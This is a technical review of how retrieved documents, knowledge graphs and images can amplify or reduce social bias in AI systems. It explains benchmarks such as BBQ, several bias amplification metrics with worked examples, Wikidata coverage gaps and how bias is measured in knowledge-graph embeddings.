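# Bias amplification from retrieved documents, knowledge graphs and images, and how fairness is audited

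## How documents, graphs and images reach a model, and what bias amplification means

Bias amplification occurs when an AI system's outputs are more skewed for or against a social group than some baseline, such as the system's training data. Many current systems also use *context*, the material they receive at the moment of use, such as documents fetched by a search step, facts from a database, photographs, and details about the person asking. Context can increase bias by carrying stereotypes of its own, or reduce it by supplying facts that settle a question the model might otherwise answer with a stereotype. A fairness audit tests a system's outputs against a standard of equal treatment or equal outcomes. Because context can affect those outputs, the same model may pass with one set of documents and fail with another.

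### From a question to an answer

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and it can answer many questions from what it retained. That knowledge goes out of date, and correcting it takes more training. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, therefore joined a language model to a searchable store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents that seem relevant to a question, and the model then answers with those documents in its input.

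*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) uses an example in which a board meeting could not start at 9 am because a man and a woman were late. The question is "Who was the secretary?", and the choices are the man, the woman and "unknown". Nothing in the scenario identifies the secretary, so "unknown" is the right answer.

The system searches a collection called its *corpus*. A company's corpus might hold manuals and web pages, which software cuts into short passages. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from 64,142 single sentences, taken from nine existing bias datasets that pair stereotypes with their reversals ("women don't know how to drive", "men don't know how to drive"). This let them search only the stereotypes, only the reversals, or both.

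The *retriever* selects and ranks the documents. Some retrievers match words. BM25, the standard formula for this, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so a sentence containing "secretary" scores well if the query contains it too. Other retrievers use an *embedder*, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system computes vectors for the corpus in advance, computes one for the query, and takes the documents whose vectors are nearest to it. A sentence about a typist may then rank high without sharing any words with the query. But the embedder was also trained on human writing, and if it places "secretary" closer to "woman" than to "man", the selection is skewed before the language model receives any documents.

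Some systems sort the retrieved documents a second time. In a typical arrangement described in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the retriever returns 30 documents, a more thorough scoring model called a reranker reorders them, and only the top five are passed on.

The *generator*, the language model that writes the answer, receives only those few documents from the corpus. Zhang and colleagues placed ten sentences above the question under the heading "Social Impressions", warned that the sentences might contain stereotypes, and asked for a choice of A, B or C. In a companion example about a boy and a girl in a math class, one model chose "not enough information" when it had no documents. It switched to "the girl" as the weaker student once the prompt included a sentence to the effect that boys are better at math, even though the documents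 contained no information about either child.

A skewed answer of this sort can come from the corpus, the retriever or the generator, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* that errors and biases from the separate stages can compound and become hard to trace.

### Facts from graphs, and images

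A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Wikidata, a public graph used in many research projects, has millions of them. To use a graph with a language model, a system has to turn triples into text, usually by a crude method. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) take the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", find the novel in the graph and collect the triples attached to it. They write out each triple unchanged, for instance "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)", and place the list before the question.

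Selection matters here as much as it does with documents. In one common test set, 27% of the questions concern entities with more than 1,000 triples, most of them irrelevant. Baek and colleagues use an embedder to keep only the triples most similar to the question. (Other systems follow the links of the graph directly and need no vectors for the search.)

*Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) found that bare lists of triples served language models better than fluent sentences. On questions that needed a single fact, ChatGPT was right 73% of the time with shuffled triples and 55% of the time with the human-written documents from which annotators had drawn those triples. Noisy or incomplete triples hurt larger models more than smaller ones. When the triples do not suffice, the prompt in *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) instructs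 the model to fall back on its internal knowledge, which can bring in whatever associations the model learned in training.

A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input. In the most common design, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each, and another layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for pieces of words. The model then processes patches and words as one sequence and writes text in reply. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts such mixed input, up to a million tokens (word pieces or their image equivalents) at a time. For the study of bias, images differ from documents mainly because a photograph of a person usually shows their sex, age and skin color, which a text can leave out.

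### Social bias and the harm it does

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal outcomes for them, that stems from historical and structural power imbalances. They define a social group as any part of the population that shares an identity trait, such as age, religion or disability. Most experiments use a simpler definition of bias that doesn't address its origins. They look for a systematic skew in outputs for or against a group, including reliance on stereotypes. The skew must be systematic because a single wrong guess about one person is little evidence of bias. Zhang and colleagues define a stereotype as a widely held but oversimplified and fixed belief about the members of a group.

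Researchers distinguish between representational and allocational harms. A system causes representational harm when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, and allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans, unfairly. A model that guesses "the woman" in the secretary example causes representational harm. If an employer used the same model to rank applicants, and it recommended women for clerical posts and men for management, the harm would be allocational. Such harm can occur without any mention of sex. Gallegos and colleagues also count indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral system disadvantages a group through proxies.

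Papers differ in how they classify plain differences in quality, such as when a system answers questions about one group less accurately. Gallegos and colleagues put them under portrayal. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category called "capability fairness".

The distinction matters in practice because researchers have measured stereotyping more often than harms of allocation. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave harms of allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many of the rest measured stereotyping and cited its supposed effects on tasks such as résumé filtering, without testing for those effects. The balance may have shifted since 2020, but inferring harms of allocation from stereotyping is no safer now. A stereotyped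 answer to a quiz question is a reason to check a hiring tool, but it is little help in estimating how many people the tool would wrongly reject.

### The BBQ benchmark

The secretary question comes from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which many of the experiments on context use. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (*BBQ*, 2021) wrote it by hand around stereotypes with documented harms. It has 58,492 questions, generated from 325 templates, on nine subjects: age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socio-economic status. Two further sets combine race with gender and race with socio-economic status.

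Each template produces questions in sets of four. Two are *ambiguous* because the scenario names two people and gives no reason to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other two are *disambiguated* by an added passage that settles the answer. In the secretary example, this passage states that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, so the correct answer is the man. Without the disambiguated questions, a model that always answered "unknown" would look perfectly fair.

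Within each pair, one question invites the stereotype ("Who is bad at math?") and the other reverses it ("Who is good at math?"). Using both helps distinguish a model that applies the stereotype from one that answers "the girl" to both questions because of a general preference for the phrase. Parrish and colleagues also swapped the order in which the two people appear, since order affects answers. On a sample of the questions, individual crowdworkers chose the intended answer 95.7% of the time, and majority votes did so 99.7% of the time.

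The bias score for ambiguous questions combines how often a model guesses with how one-sided its guesses are:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ all definite answers − 1)

Suppose a model gets 100 ambiguous questions. It answers "unknown" 40 times, gives the stereotyped answer 45 times and the opposite answer 15 times. Its accuracy is 40%, and its score is 0.6 × (2 × 45/60 − 1) = 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean the stereotyped answer every time, and −100% the opposite answer every time. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler formula, stereotyped answers minus opposite answers, divided by the number of questions. For ambiguous questions it gives the same result: (45 − 15)/100 = 0.30.

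A model can score zero by answering "unknown" throughout or by guessing constantly with its errors balanced, so accuracy has to be reported beside the score. Averages over the whole benchmark can also mislead, because the categories differ greatly in size. In the category counts from *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), the three sets involving race make up 34,000 questions, or 58% of the total, while sexual orientation has 864. Parrish and colleagues warn that BBQ covers stereotypes from the English-speaking United States, in very short scenarios, and that a low score does not prove a model unbiased.

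Even so, the benchmark is still used. Anthropic lists it among the bias evaluations in one of its system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release), and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses its two question types to test a debiasing method. Other researchers have written Chinese and Japanese versions.

### Three baselines for amplification

To say that a system amplifies bias is to make a comparison, and researchers compare with three different things.

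The oldest baseline is the training data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) say a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training statistics would suggest. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that a model can therefore assign a label to men and women at very unequal rates without amplifying bias, if the training data were just as unequal. This baseline suits image classifiers because researchers can count the labels in their training sets. It is much harder to apply to a commercial language model whose developer has not released the training text.

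Studies of RAG more often use the same model without the added context as their baseline. They compare its answers to the same question with and without retrieved documents, and attribute the difference to the documents. Someone deciding whether to turn on retrieval needs this comparison.

The remaining baseline is the context. By this measure, a system amplifies bias if its answers are more skewed than the documents in the prompt. Park and colleagues examined both the retrieved documents and the answers, using questions for which a man and a woman were equally correct answers. On eight of nine topics, the woman's Wikipedia article was more likely than the man's to be among the five documents that reached the generator. Yet the system's answers favored the man on four of the nine topics, which a test of the retrieved documents alone would have missed.

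Comparing one system with the three baselines can lead to three different conclusions. Suppose that the imaginary model that scored 30% above had retrieved documents in its prompt, and that all 100 questions were about secretaries. It named the woman in 45 of its 60 definite answers, or 75%. All of these figures are invented.

| Baseline | Share of women among secretaries of stated sex | Verdict on the model's 75% |
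|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90% | Bias reduced |
| Same model without documents | 60% (6 of 10 definite answers) | Bias amplified |
| Retrieved documents | 75% | Bias reproduced |

All three verdicts are correct, but the answers are still unacceptable because "unknown" was right in all 100 cases. The choice of measure can also matter as much as the choice of baseline. The table does not show that the model guessed only 10 times without documents and 60 times with them, so its BBQ score rose from 2% to 30%.

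Authors often leave the baseline unstated, or state one and measure another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes model outputs as in some cases amplifying people's implicit associations and social hierarchies, which would make society the baseline. But one of the two works it cites for this, *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), defines amplification relative to training data. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that generated texts often amplify the biases "present in the retrieved documents", but their main comparison is with the same models without retrieval. When they retrieved only from stereotypes, one mid-sized model's score rose to 24%, from 10% without retrieval. This is a clear increase, but the answers were still less biased than the corpus, which consisted entirely of stereotypes.

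## What theory says about when a model exaggerates a bias

Most theory of bias amplification is about classifiers, which choose labels from a fixed list, and it measures amplification against their training data. Researchers developed it mainly on photographs, so applying it to a language model with documents in its prompt takes some care. The theory explains how a mild skew can become a strong one even when training goes well, and why some ways of counting fail to detect the change.

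### The first measure and its flaws

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied two collections of photographs, imSitu, which is labeled with activities and who performs them, and COCO, which is labeled with the objects in each picture. For each activity or object, they computed a bias score, which is one gender's share of the people pictured with it. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the imSitu training set. The trained model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of the pictures it labeled as cooking, so the amplification was 0.17.

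The score for a whole dataset is the sum of the changes for pairs of gender and label with a training score above one half, divided by the number of labels. It was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO. Amplification was larger where the data were already lopsided. Among labels with a training score above 0.7 for either gender, it averaged 0.072 in imSitu and 0.081 in COCO. However, only 46% of the imSitu verbs showed any amplification.

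Wang and Russakovsky went back to the released COCO predictions and found several problems with this measure. One is that it doesn't account for how common each group is. Men make up 71% of the people in COCO but appear in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The measure still classes ovens as a male object because 56% is more than half. The trained model exaggerated the association with women by predicting even fewer men with ovens, but the measure came out at −0.10, which looks like a reduction in bias.

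The measure also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. A model could produce this rise by predicting keyboards that aren't there in pictures of men, or by mistaking women at keyboards for men. Wang and Russakovsky tested both possibilities and traced the rise to the gender predictions. The model predicted keyboards in pictures of men less often than they appeared in the labels, but it classified 78% of the people at keyboards as men, when the true figure was 70%.

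Another problem is that the metric counts only positive associations. Suppose two groups have 50 members each, and a label applies to 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that wrongly removes the label from those 10 people scores 0.20. A model that wrongly adds it to the remaining 10 people in the first group scores 0.033, though both models make 10 errors that widen the gap between the groups.

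The COCO result also depended heavily on the model's classification cut-off. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, against a true rate of 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two rates matched, measured amplification on the test set fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which keeps predicted gender ratios close to those in the training data, reduced it only to 0.021.

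### Directional bias amplification

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement computes a separate value for each direction of influence. Let A be a group, such as women, and T a task, such as recognizing cooking. For every pair of group and task, the measure takes a change Δ, gives it a sign, and averages the results:

BiasAmp = average over all pairs of [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

The term y accounts for the base rates. It equals 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(A and T) > P(A) × P(T). Otherwise it equals 0, and the sign of Δ flips. A negative Δ therefore adds to the total when the group and the task are negatively associated, just as a positive Δ does when they are positively associated.

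The definition of Δ depends on the direction:

- Group to task: Δ = P(model predicts cooking | woman) − P(label is cooking | woman)
- Task to group: Δ = P(model predicts woman | cooking) − P(label is woman | cooking)

Suppose a dataset has 100 women and 100 men, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men have the label "cooking". Women who cook are 30% of the dataset, more than the 25% (0.5 × 0.5) expected if gender and cooking were independent, so y is 1 for women. Men who cook are only 20%, so y is 0 for men. If a model predicts cooking for 75 of the women and 25 of the men, the change is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 for women and 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15 for men. Flipping the sign for men, where y is 0, makes both values 0.15, so the average is 0.15.

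The older measure also gives 0.15 here, because women's share of the cooks rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The two measures differ if the number of men triples and the rates stay the same. The labels then show 60 women and 120 men cooking, and the model predicts 75 of each. Men's share of the cooks falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so the older measure gives −0.17. The directional measure still gives 0.15, because neither group's rates have changed.

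To measure amplification in the other direction, from task to group, the model has to predict gender as well. If 60 of the 100 cooks in the original dataset were women and the model identified 70 as women, task-to-group amplification would be 0.10. A developer can remove this kind of amplification by not having the model predict gender, which Wang and Russakovsky recommend in most cases.

One test of the distinction masked out the people in COCO pictures. Task-to-group amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as expected of a model that has to infer gender from the surrounding objects. Group-to-task amplification fell from about zero to −0.005. The older measure showed only an increase, from 0.010 to 0.019, which might suggest that hiding people's gender makes the object predictions more biased.

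Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English learners' schoolwork, subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. In the cooking example, this gives 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, twice the directional score for the same predictions. Scores also vary between training runs of the same model. Of 48 fairness papers Wang and Russakovsky surveyed, 25 had no error bars.

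A bias amplification score of zero means only that the model matches its baseline. In one analysis, COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification, but its false alarm rate differed greatly between two racial groups.

### Why the most accurate classifier can amplify

Suppose that the pictures of the 100 women and 100 men are so blurred that gender is the only usable feature. The most accurate classifier then predicts cooking for every woman, because 60% of the women are cooking, and for no man, because most of the men are not. It is right 60% of the time, and its amplification is 0.40.

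A classifier could instead sample at the learned rates, predicting cooking for a random 60% of the women and 40% of the men. On average this gives no amplification, but accuracy falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) makes the same comparison for models whose outputs become training data for later models. Its example is a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. Choosing the more likely label each time makes the imbalance worse, while sampling keeps it at two to one.

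Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large the effect is when other features are available. Their definition has no social groups in it. They take the share of cases that a classifier assigns to the more common class and subtract the share that truly belong there. Call the true share p, and let D be the distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, the best possible classifier overpredicts the common class by

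1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. As D approaches zero, both Φ terms vanish and 1 − p remains. With p = 0.6 that is 0.40, the same as in the cooking example. This is because "cooking" is the common class among the women and "not cooking" is the common class among the men, and the classifier overpredicts each by 0.40.

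Better evidence shrinks the effect quickly. With p still at 0.6, the formula gives 0.20 for D = 0.5, 0.08 for D = 1 and 0.02 for D = 2. If pans and stoves were clearly visible, the classifier would gain little from using gender. If the classes are evenly split, the best classifier doesn't amplify the bias at all.

Leino and colleagues call this component unavoidable, because any change that removes it makes the classifier less accurate. They also found an avoidable component, which arises because gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to give too much weight to weakly informative features when training data are scarce. If most of those features point towards the same class, their combined weight leads the model to overpredict it, even when the classes are evenly split. In a network trained to predict which celebrity photographs people had labeled "attractive", removing such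 features cut the overprediction from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2. Accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. An amplification score alone can't show which component is causing the amplification, or whether reducing it will lower accuracy.

### What makes amplification larger or smaller

Hall and colleagues varied the conditions of training one at a time. They randomly split the classes in standard image datasets into two halves and trained networks to tell the halves apart. To create artificial groups, they inverted some of the images. Inversion had nothing to do with what an image showed, but by inverting more images from one half than from the other, they could set the skew anywhere from none to total. The 60/40 split in the cooking example would be a fairly mild skew.

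Amplification was zero without a skew and grew with the skew until the data were so one-sided that there was little left to exaggerate. As networks got larger, amplification fell and then rose. The smallest networks amplified a lot, probably because they had to rely on inversion, the easiest cue. Hall and colleagues suggest that the largest could learn the content of the pictures and still use inversion to become more confident. Regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, showed a similar pattern, but the penalty that minimized amplification was nearly three times the one that maximized accuracy.

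More training data generally reduced amplification. Very little data also reduced it, presumably because the networks never learned the skew. During training, amplification was strongest early, declined as the networks learned to recognize the content, and rose slightly near the end.

The researchers suspected that much of this came from inversion being easier to recognize than content. When they swapped the two, so that the networks predicted inversion and content defined the groups, the networks reduced the bias early in training. In another experiment, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group and varied how visible each was. The networks reduced the bias when the class picture was clearer, but amplification rose steadily once the group picture became more visible than the class picture.

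The relative difficulty of the two cues is therefore the most useful finding for predicting amplification, but also the hardest to act on, since developers usually can't choose how visible a person's gender or age is. The experiments covered only image classification with two classes and two groups, and Hall and colleagues list language modeling among the areas that need separate study.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyzes simple linear models mathematically. It too suggests that there may be a best amount of regularization or training time, which supports the advice to tune these settings. But it defines amplification as the gap in error between two groups when they share a model, divided by the gap when each group has its own. This ratio can exceed 1 even if the groups are equally large. The paper doesn't confirm the results of Hall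 and colleagues, because a model can make equally many errors on two groups and still stereotype both.

### Balanced data and hidden cues

Balancing the training data is an obvious remedy, but both measures described so far can then give zero even when the model's predictions are skewed. Suppose 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men have the cooking label, and a model predicts cooking for 75 women and 25 men. The older measure gives zero because it counts only pairs with a training score above one half, and there aren't any. In the directional measure, no pair occurs together more often than chance, so y is 0 for both groups, and the changes of 0.25 and −0.25 get the same sign and cancel.

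Models do behave like this, because balancing the labels does not correct imbalances in unlabeled features. In an example from Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), children often appear in cooking pictures, and they appear with women more often than with men. A model can then associate children with cooking and predict cooking for too many women.

To detect such effects, they trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. On a balanced version of COCO, the attacker was right 53% of the time with the true labels, which is close to chance, and 63% of the time with the first model's outputs. They call the first rate dataset leakage and the second model leakage. They define amplification as model leakage minus dataset leakage, after adjusting for the model's ordinary errors. Amplification was 10.4 percentage points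 on the balanced COCO data and 9.9 on the original, unbalanced data. On imSitu, it was 21.6 points with balancing and 20.5 without.

These numbers may overstate the problem somewhat. The attacker received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but detailed numerical scores from the model, and such scores can contain information about gender that never changes a prediction.

Combinations of labels can also hide a skew. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) point out in *Men Also Do Laundry* that in imSitu, men predominate among people unloading things and among people indoors, yet most people unloading things indoors are women. In a test with artificial marks on pictures of digits, they balanced each mark across two groups but left the combinations skewed. For one pair of marks, one group's share rose from 80% in training to 92% in the predictions, while measures based on single labels stayed at zero.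 Their own measure covers combinations. It uses absolute values so that increases and decreases can't cancel, but this also means it can't distinguish a model that amplifies bias from one that reduces it.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, add direction to the attacker method. DPA stands for directional predictability amplification. For the group-to-task direction, one attacker predicts the true labels from gender, and another predicts the model's outputs from gender. If Q is each attacker's accuracy, then

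DPA = (Q for model − Q for data) ÷ (Q for model + Q for data)

In the balanced cooking example, gender predicts the true label 50% of the time and the model's output 75% of the time. DPA is therefore 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20, whereas the two older measures gave zero. Before making the comparison, Tokas and colleagues randomly flip some of the true labels until they contain as many errors as the model's predictions, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

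On a balanced part of COCO, DPA for the task-to-group direction rose from 0.02 to 0.10 as the researchers hid more of each person and the network relied more on the background, while the directional measure stayed at zero. On balanced imSitu data, DPA ranked nine networks in the same order as a separate test of how strongly gender influenced their predictions. All nine scores were below 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the result is stronger evidence that DPA can rank models than that the size of a score is meaningful.

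DPA also treats unequal numbers as a bias, which is wrong for some purposes. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires 50 men and 25 women, both groups have a hiring rate of 25%, so the directional measure finds no bias in the data. DPA does find a bias, and may therefore understate how much bias a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for hiring data, and DPA where equal numbers in every combination of group and outcome is a sensible ideal.

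### What carries over to generators

A generator can also exaggerate a bias by always choosing the likeliest answer instead of sampling. If 60% of the retrieved documents about secretaries describe women, a generator that always names the likelier gender will answer "the woman" every time, which again exceeds the rate in the documents by 0.40. Language models can sample their words, but this may not be enough to restore the original rates. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to choose between two actions at stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, leading models chose one action almost every time, although they came close to the target when given an outside source of randomness. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.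 Neither experiment involved social groups, so they show a general tendency towards the most typical answer but do not measure social bias.

The two directions also apply here. A model can go from task to group, as when it guesses that the secretary is a woman, or from group to task, as when it suggests secretarial work to a woman. An experiment on one direction gives little information about the other.

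Leino and colleagues' unavoidable component, however, arises because their classifiers have to pick one of two labels. A generator answering an ambiguous BBQ question can choose "unknown", which is correct and doesn't amplify bias, so accuracy and fairness don't conflict. They may conflict again if the user insists on a name, or if the system has to rank applicants on little evidence.

Open-ended text may also have no correct rate to compare with. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then scored the same outputs against several baselines. Task-to-group amplification was 0.137 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labor statistics.

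Even when the training data is the agreed baseline, the comparison can mislead if the training and test data differ in other ways. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. The model appeared to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation, but many training captions stated the person's gender, while the test prompts did not. The amplification disappeared when the researchers compared the outputs only with training pictures whose captions left gender out. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) warns that classifiers can have a similar problem, because a score that compares training data with test predictions may partly reflect differences between the two sets of pictures.

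Hall and colleagues' finding about difficulty suggests that generators may give stereotyped answers more often when the evidence is harder to extract. A name or a face reveals a person's likely group at once, while the fact needed to answer the question may be deep in a long document. But their experiments concern what a network learns during training, which is a different process from using a prompt. The other factors they varied, such as model size and training time, are fixed once a model is in use. They may affect how strongly it responds to documents in general, but they can't explain why its answers become more stereotyped with one set of documents than with another.

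## Bias in the content and structure of knowledge graphs

A system that takes its facts from a knowledge graph can give skewed answers even if every fact is true. Some groups have few entries, or few facts in each entry. The graph's *schema*, meaning the relations and categories that editors can use, may not let them record certain information. Software that predicts missing facts learns from the existing ones, so an imbalance among the people already in the graph can skew its guesses about others. Researchers have counted entries and tested predictions in some detail, but have hardly measured the effect of schemas.

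### Who has an entry, and how many facts it holds

Most of this research uses Wikidata, which volunteers and automated programs edit. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analyzed entries for 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026. Women made up 28.7% of those with a stated gender. The share was 15.6% in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) and about 22% in the October 2019 data that Zhang and Terveen (2021) analyzed in *Quantifying the Gap*. It also varies widely by occupation. In Kronk's data, women were 11% of physicists, 50% of opera singers and 81% of nurses.

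The regional skew is larger. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements but have 14% of the world's population. Only 38% of the people had a citizenship statement, so the true share could be somewhat different. Missing data matter even more for birthplaces. Kronk classified 2.5% of birthplaces as rural, while 27.4% of the world population is rural, but could not classify another 508,000 birthplaces, often because the place had no coordinates. If all of those were villages, the rural share would be 23.6%.

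Figures on race are even weaker. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, grouped the 50 most common ethnicities into races and found that white people were 38% of the total and 84% of scientists. They conclude that Wikidata underrepresents every other race, but their overall figures put Black people at 18.6%, compared with 14.8% of the world population, and Asian people at 39.4%, compared with 31.1%. This is probably because editors record ethnicity selectively, so the percentages partly reflect whose ethnicity they thought worth recording. Kronk found an ethnicity for only 1.2% of people, and the most common one was African American.

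Whether Wikidata adds to gender inequality or copies it depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and Terveen compared Americans born since 1950 in five academic professions with employment statistics and with the winners of professional awards. Wikidata had a much smaller share of women than the professions did, but about the same share as the award lists, although a test on five professions could only have detected a large difference. Much of the overall gender gap came from which occupations Wikidata covers. American football players, 99.8% of them men, were among the largest groups in nearly every five-year range of birth dates.

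Even people who have an entry may have few facts recorded in it. In the five academic professions, the gender gap was small, as women's entries averaged 18.4 facts and men's 19.7. The gap between cultures seems much wider. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, cites an analysis in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western artworks.

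### What the schema allows

Editors can record a fact only if the graph has a relation and a category for it. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) gives examples of how the choice of relations and categories can encode a view of society. A schema may limit how many people a person can be married to, or offer "terrorist" but not "protestor" as a category. In one medical case, gaps in the categories led to underreporting of race-related incidents.

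Wikidata has no single formal schema. Its communities write templates for particular kinds of entry. Ripoll and colleagues found templates for Swedish soccer players and Chilean women's football players, but for no other country's players. Editors of other players' entries have to decide for themselves what to record. This could produce richer entries for some nationalities than for others, though neither review reports an experiment that separates the effect of a template from that of having more editors. Schema choices also affect researchers' counts. Wikidata labels trans women separately from "female", so a query for women that uses only "female" leaves them out.

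### How TransE predicts a missing fact

Because graphs have many gaps, developers often try to predict the missing facts, a task called *link prediction*. A common approach is knowledge graph embedding, which learns a vector for every item and relation. In TransE, one of the simplest methods, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the object's vector.

As a toy example with two numbers per vector, suppose training has placed a woman called Ana at (1, 1) and the relation "has occupation" at (2, 0). Adding them gives (3, 1). If "nurse" is at (3, 2) and "banker" is at (3, −2), the result is 1 unit from nurse and 3 units from banker, so the model predicts that Ana is a nurse. If the relation "has gender" is at (−1, 0), adding it to Ana's vector gives (0, 1), the position of "female". "Male" is at (0, −1).

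Training sets these positions automatically. It starts from random vectors and adjusts them so that true triples score better than false ones, which the software makes by swapping random items into true ones. If most nurses in the graph are women, placing "nurse" where women's vectors tend to land improves the scores. That position then makes the model more likely to predict nursing for a woman whose occupation is missing.

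### Measuring the bias in an embedding

Researchers who study word vectors often measure bias by the distance between two words. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) point out that this doesn't work for graphs, because the model adds a relation to one entity's vector before comparing it with another's. Ana's vector could be close to "nurse" and still be near "banker" after the addition.

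They also compared two people by subtracting Michelle Obama's score for each profession from Barack Obama's. The results were mostly noise. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female professions, although Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Averaging over many such pairs would not help much, since it would mainly show whether the model had learned people's real jobs.

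Their solution is to change one person's vector and see what happens to the predictions. They use a version of TransE that scores a triple with a dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results:

score = (person + relation) · object

Ana's score is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11 for nurse and 3 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 7 for banker. Fisher and colleagues next find the direction that most increases her score for "male" minus her score for "female". With this formula, that direction is the male vector minus the female vector, (0, −2). They then move the person a small distance that way. If the step is half of that vector, Ana moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

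They then recalculate the profession scores. Ana's vector plus "has occupation" now gives (3, 0), and both professions score 9. Banker has gained 2 points and nurse has lost 2, so the embedding associates banking with men and nursing with women. The bias score of a profession is the average change over everyone in the graph. For this version of TransE, the average is actually unnecessary, because the change is the same for every person:

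bias score = step size × (male − female) · profession

This makes the measure easy to interpret. It shows how far a profession's vector points in the direction from female to male, regardless of the careers of the people in the graph.

On Wikidata, the professions with the strongest male scores included military commander (0.128), banker (0.121) and engineer (0.103). The strongest female scores included nun (0.174), homekeeper (0.120) and nurse (0.108). Some of these, such as nun, are female by definition. Fisher and colleagues let the user decide which of the others should be neutral.

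The scores generally followed the number of men and women in each profession, but not exactly. Bankers were 96% male and priests 99% male, yet banker had the higher male score (0.121 against 0.089). A profession's vector also depends on everything else linked to the people in that profession, which makes such differences hard to explain.

When Fisher and colleagues compared ethnicities, the embedding associated "publisher" with Jewish people, which reflected a real difference in rates within Wikidata. About 1% of the Jewish people in the graph were publishers, compared with 0.1% of the African Americans. The graph had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones, but ten times as many African Americans overall. The association could still cause harm by reinforcing a stereotype about Jewish people and the media.

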